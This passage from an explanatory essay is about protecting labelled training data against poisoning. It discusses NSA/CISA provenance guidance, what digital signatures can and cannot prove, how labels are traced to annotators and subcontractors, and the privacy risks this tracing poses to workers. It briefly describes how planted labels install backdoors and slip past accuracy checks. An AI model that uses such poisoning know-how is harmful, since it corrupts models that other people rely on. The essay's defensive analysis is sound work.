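Government agencies have recommended some of this record-keeping. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025), published in May 2025, together with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Its advice includes these steps:

- Keep a signed record of where data came from and how they changed, in a database that allows new entries but no edits to old ones.
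- Sign the original data, and have whoever makes a later change sign the new version.
- Check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop the run if the check fails.
- Consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data contain no material known to be compromised.

The first two steps would preserve an annotator's original label after a reviewer corrects it, which many projects seem not to do. The certificate from a supplier is less useful, because a supplier that doesn't know about a subcontractor's planted labels can sign it truthfully.

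The guidance is voluntary. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. Its publication is therefore weak evidence of what labelling vendors do.

Some of the advice also doesn't work well for planted labels. The guide suggests that adding clean data can help a model "forget" a small number of poisoned examples. But later in 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about the same number of poisoned examples could install a backdoor in a model even when its training dataset was much larger. The guide also treats a sudden, dramatic change in a model's performance as a sign of attack, but forty mislabelled vans might hardly affect overall accuracy.

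To create a digital signature, the sender's software calculates a short code from the file and signs that code with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if someone changes "van" to "truck" after the vendor signs the file, but it succeeds if an annotator entered "truck" in the first place. A valid signature shows that the file came from someone with the vendor's key and that nobody has altered it since, but it cannot show that the labels are honest. The NSA guide gives a similar warning about signed information attached to media files.

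Signatures would still reveal whether someone altered labels on the way to the buyer, and they make it hard for a vendor to deny that it supplied a particular label. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) proposes a system that protects the training software, the finished model and the test data in the same way. A buyer could also sign each version of the annotators' manual, which would have helped with the Scale AI manuals that outsiders could reportedly edit.

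### When the record names the wrong source

One account doesn't always correspond to one person. Workers can share a login, buy one, or open several, and some of the spammers whom Scale AI reportedly removed came back with their location hidden. Grouping labels by account can therefore split one person's errors across several groups, or put an honest worker's labels in the same group as a saboteur's. A sudden change in an account's working hours, speed or usual mistakes may mean that someone else has taken it over, or that the worker has changed shifts or started a harder task.

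Subcontracting causes the same problem on a larger scale. The subcontractor who planted 15 labels in each of twenty deliveries would stand out only if the record listed subcontractors as well as vendors. A contract can require vendors to name their subcontractors, but a vendor may not know who did the work if those subcontractors hired others. Rare mistakes offer a partial check. If annotators at two supposedly unrelated vendors keep making the same one, the buyer has reason to ask whether the same people work for both.

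A dishonest vendor could also falsify the record, for example by attributing one saboteur's labels to fifty colleagues. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest relying on fields that the attacker cannot change. For instance, a fraudster can misreport a card payment to the card company but cannot choose which account the payment appears on. For labels, the nearest equivalent is probably for the buyer to run the labelling software. The buyer's system would then record the account, the time and the version of the manual, although it would not show who was using the account.

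### The risk to workers

Detailed records let a buyer trace a planted label, but they also let a manager watch everything an annotator does. Shan and colleagues warn that a false positive in such a search can become a false accusation. Even a very accurate system makes many mistakes when it is applied to many people. If 1% of the two million accounts that SynchroTrap caught belonged to innocent users, it would have wrongly caught 20,000 accounts.

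The owner of an account used for abuse may also be innocent. Of the 22 groups that Facebook's investigators examined, only five consisted of fake accounts. The other 17 involved malicious browser extensions, other malware, stolen passwords or tricking users, so many of the people whose accounts took part were probably victims. Facebook's penalty was fairly mild, as it removed some of the account's likes from the previous month and blocked it from liking pages for a month. Losing a job over the same kind of evidence would harm an annotator far more.

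Buyers can reduce this risk without giving up the tests. They can protect the model immediately by setting suspicious labels aside, before anyone decides whether the annotator was dishonest. An annotator facing dismissal should first be able to see the disputed items and the version of the manual that applied, since an unclear rule may explain the errors.

The buyer also doesn't need names, because counting errors by annotator or comparing two annotators' rare mistakes requires only a code that stays the same for each person. The vendor or an independent party could keep the list that links codes to names and open it only after an investigation finds good evidence. The codes should stay the same across vendors, or the buyer won't be able to link the work of someone who works for several of them. None of the tests described here requires screen recordings, webcam images or keystroke logs.
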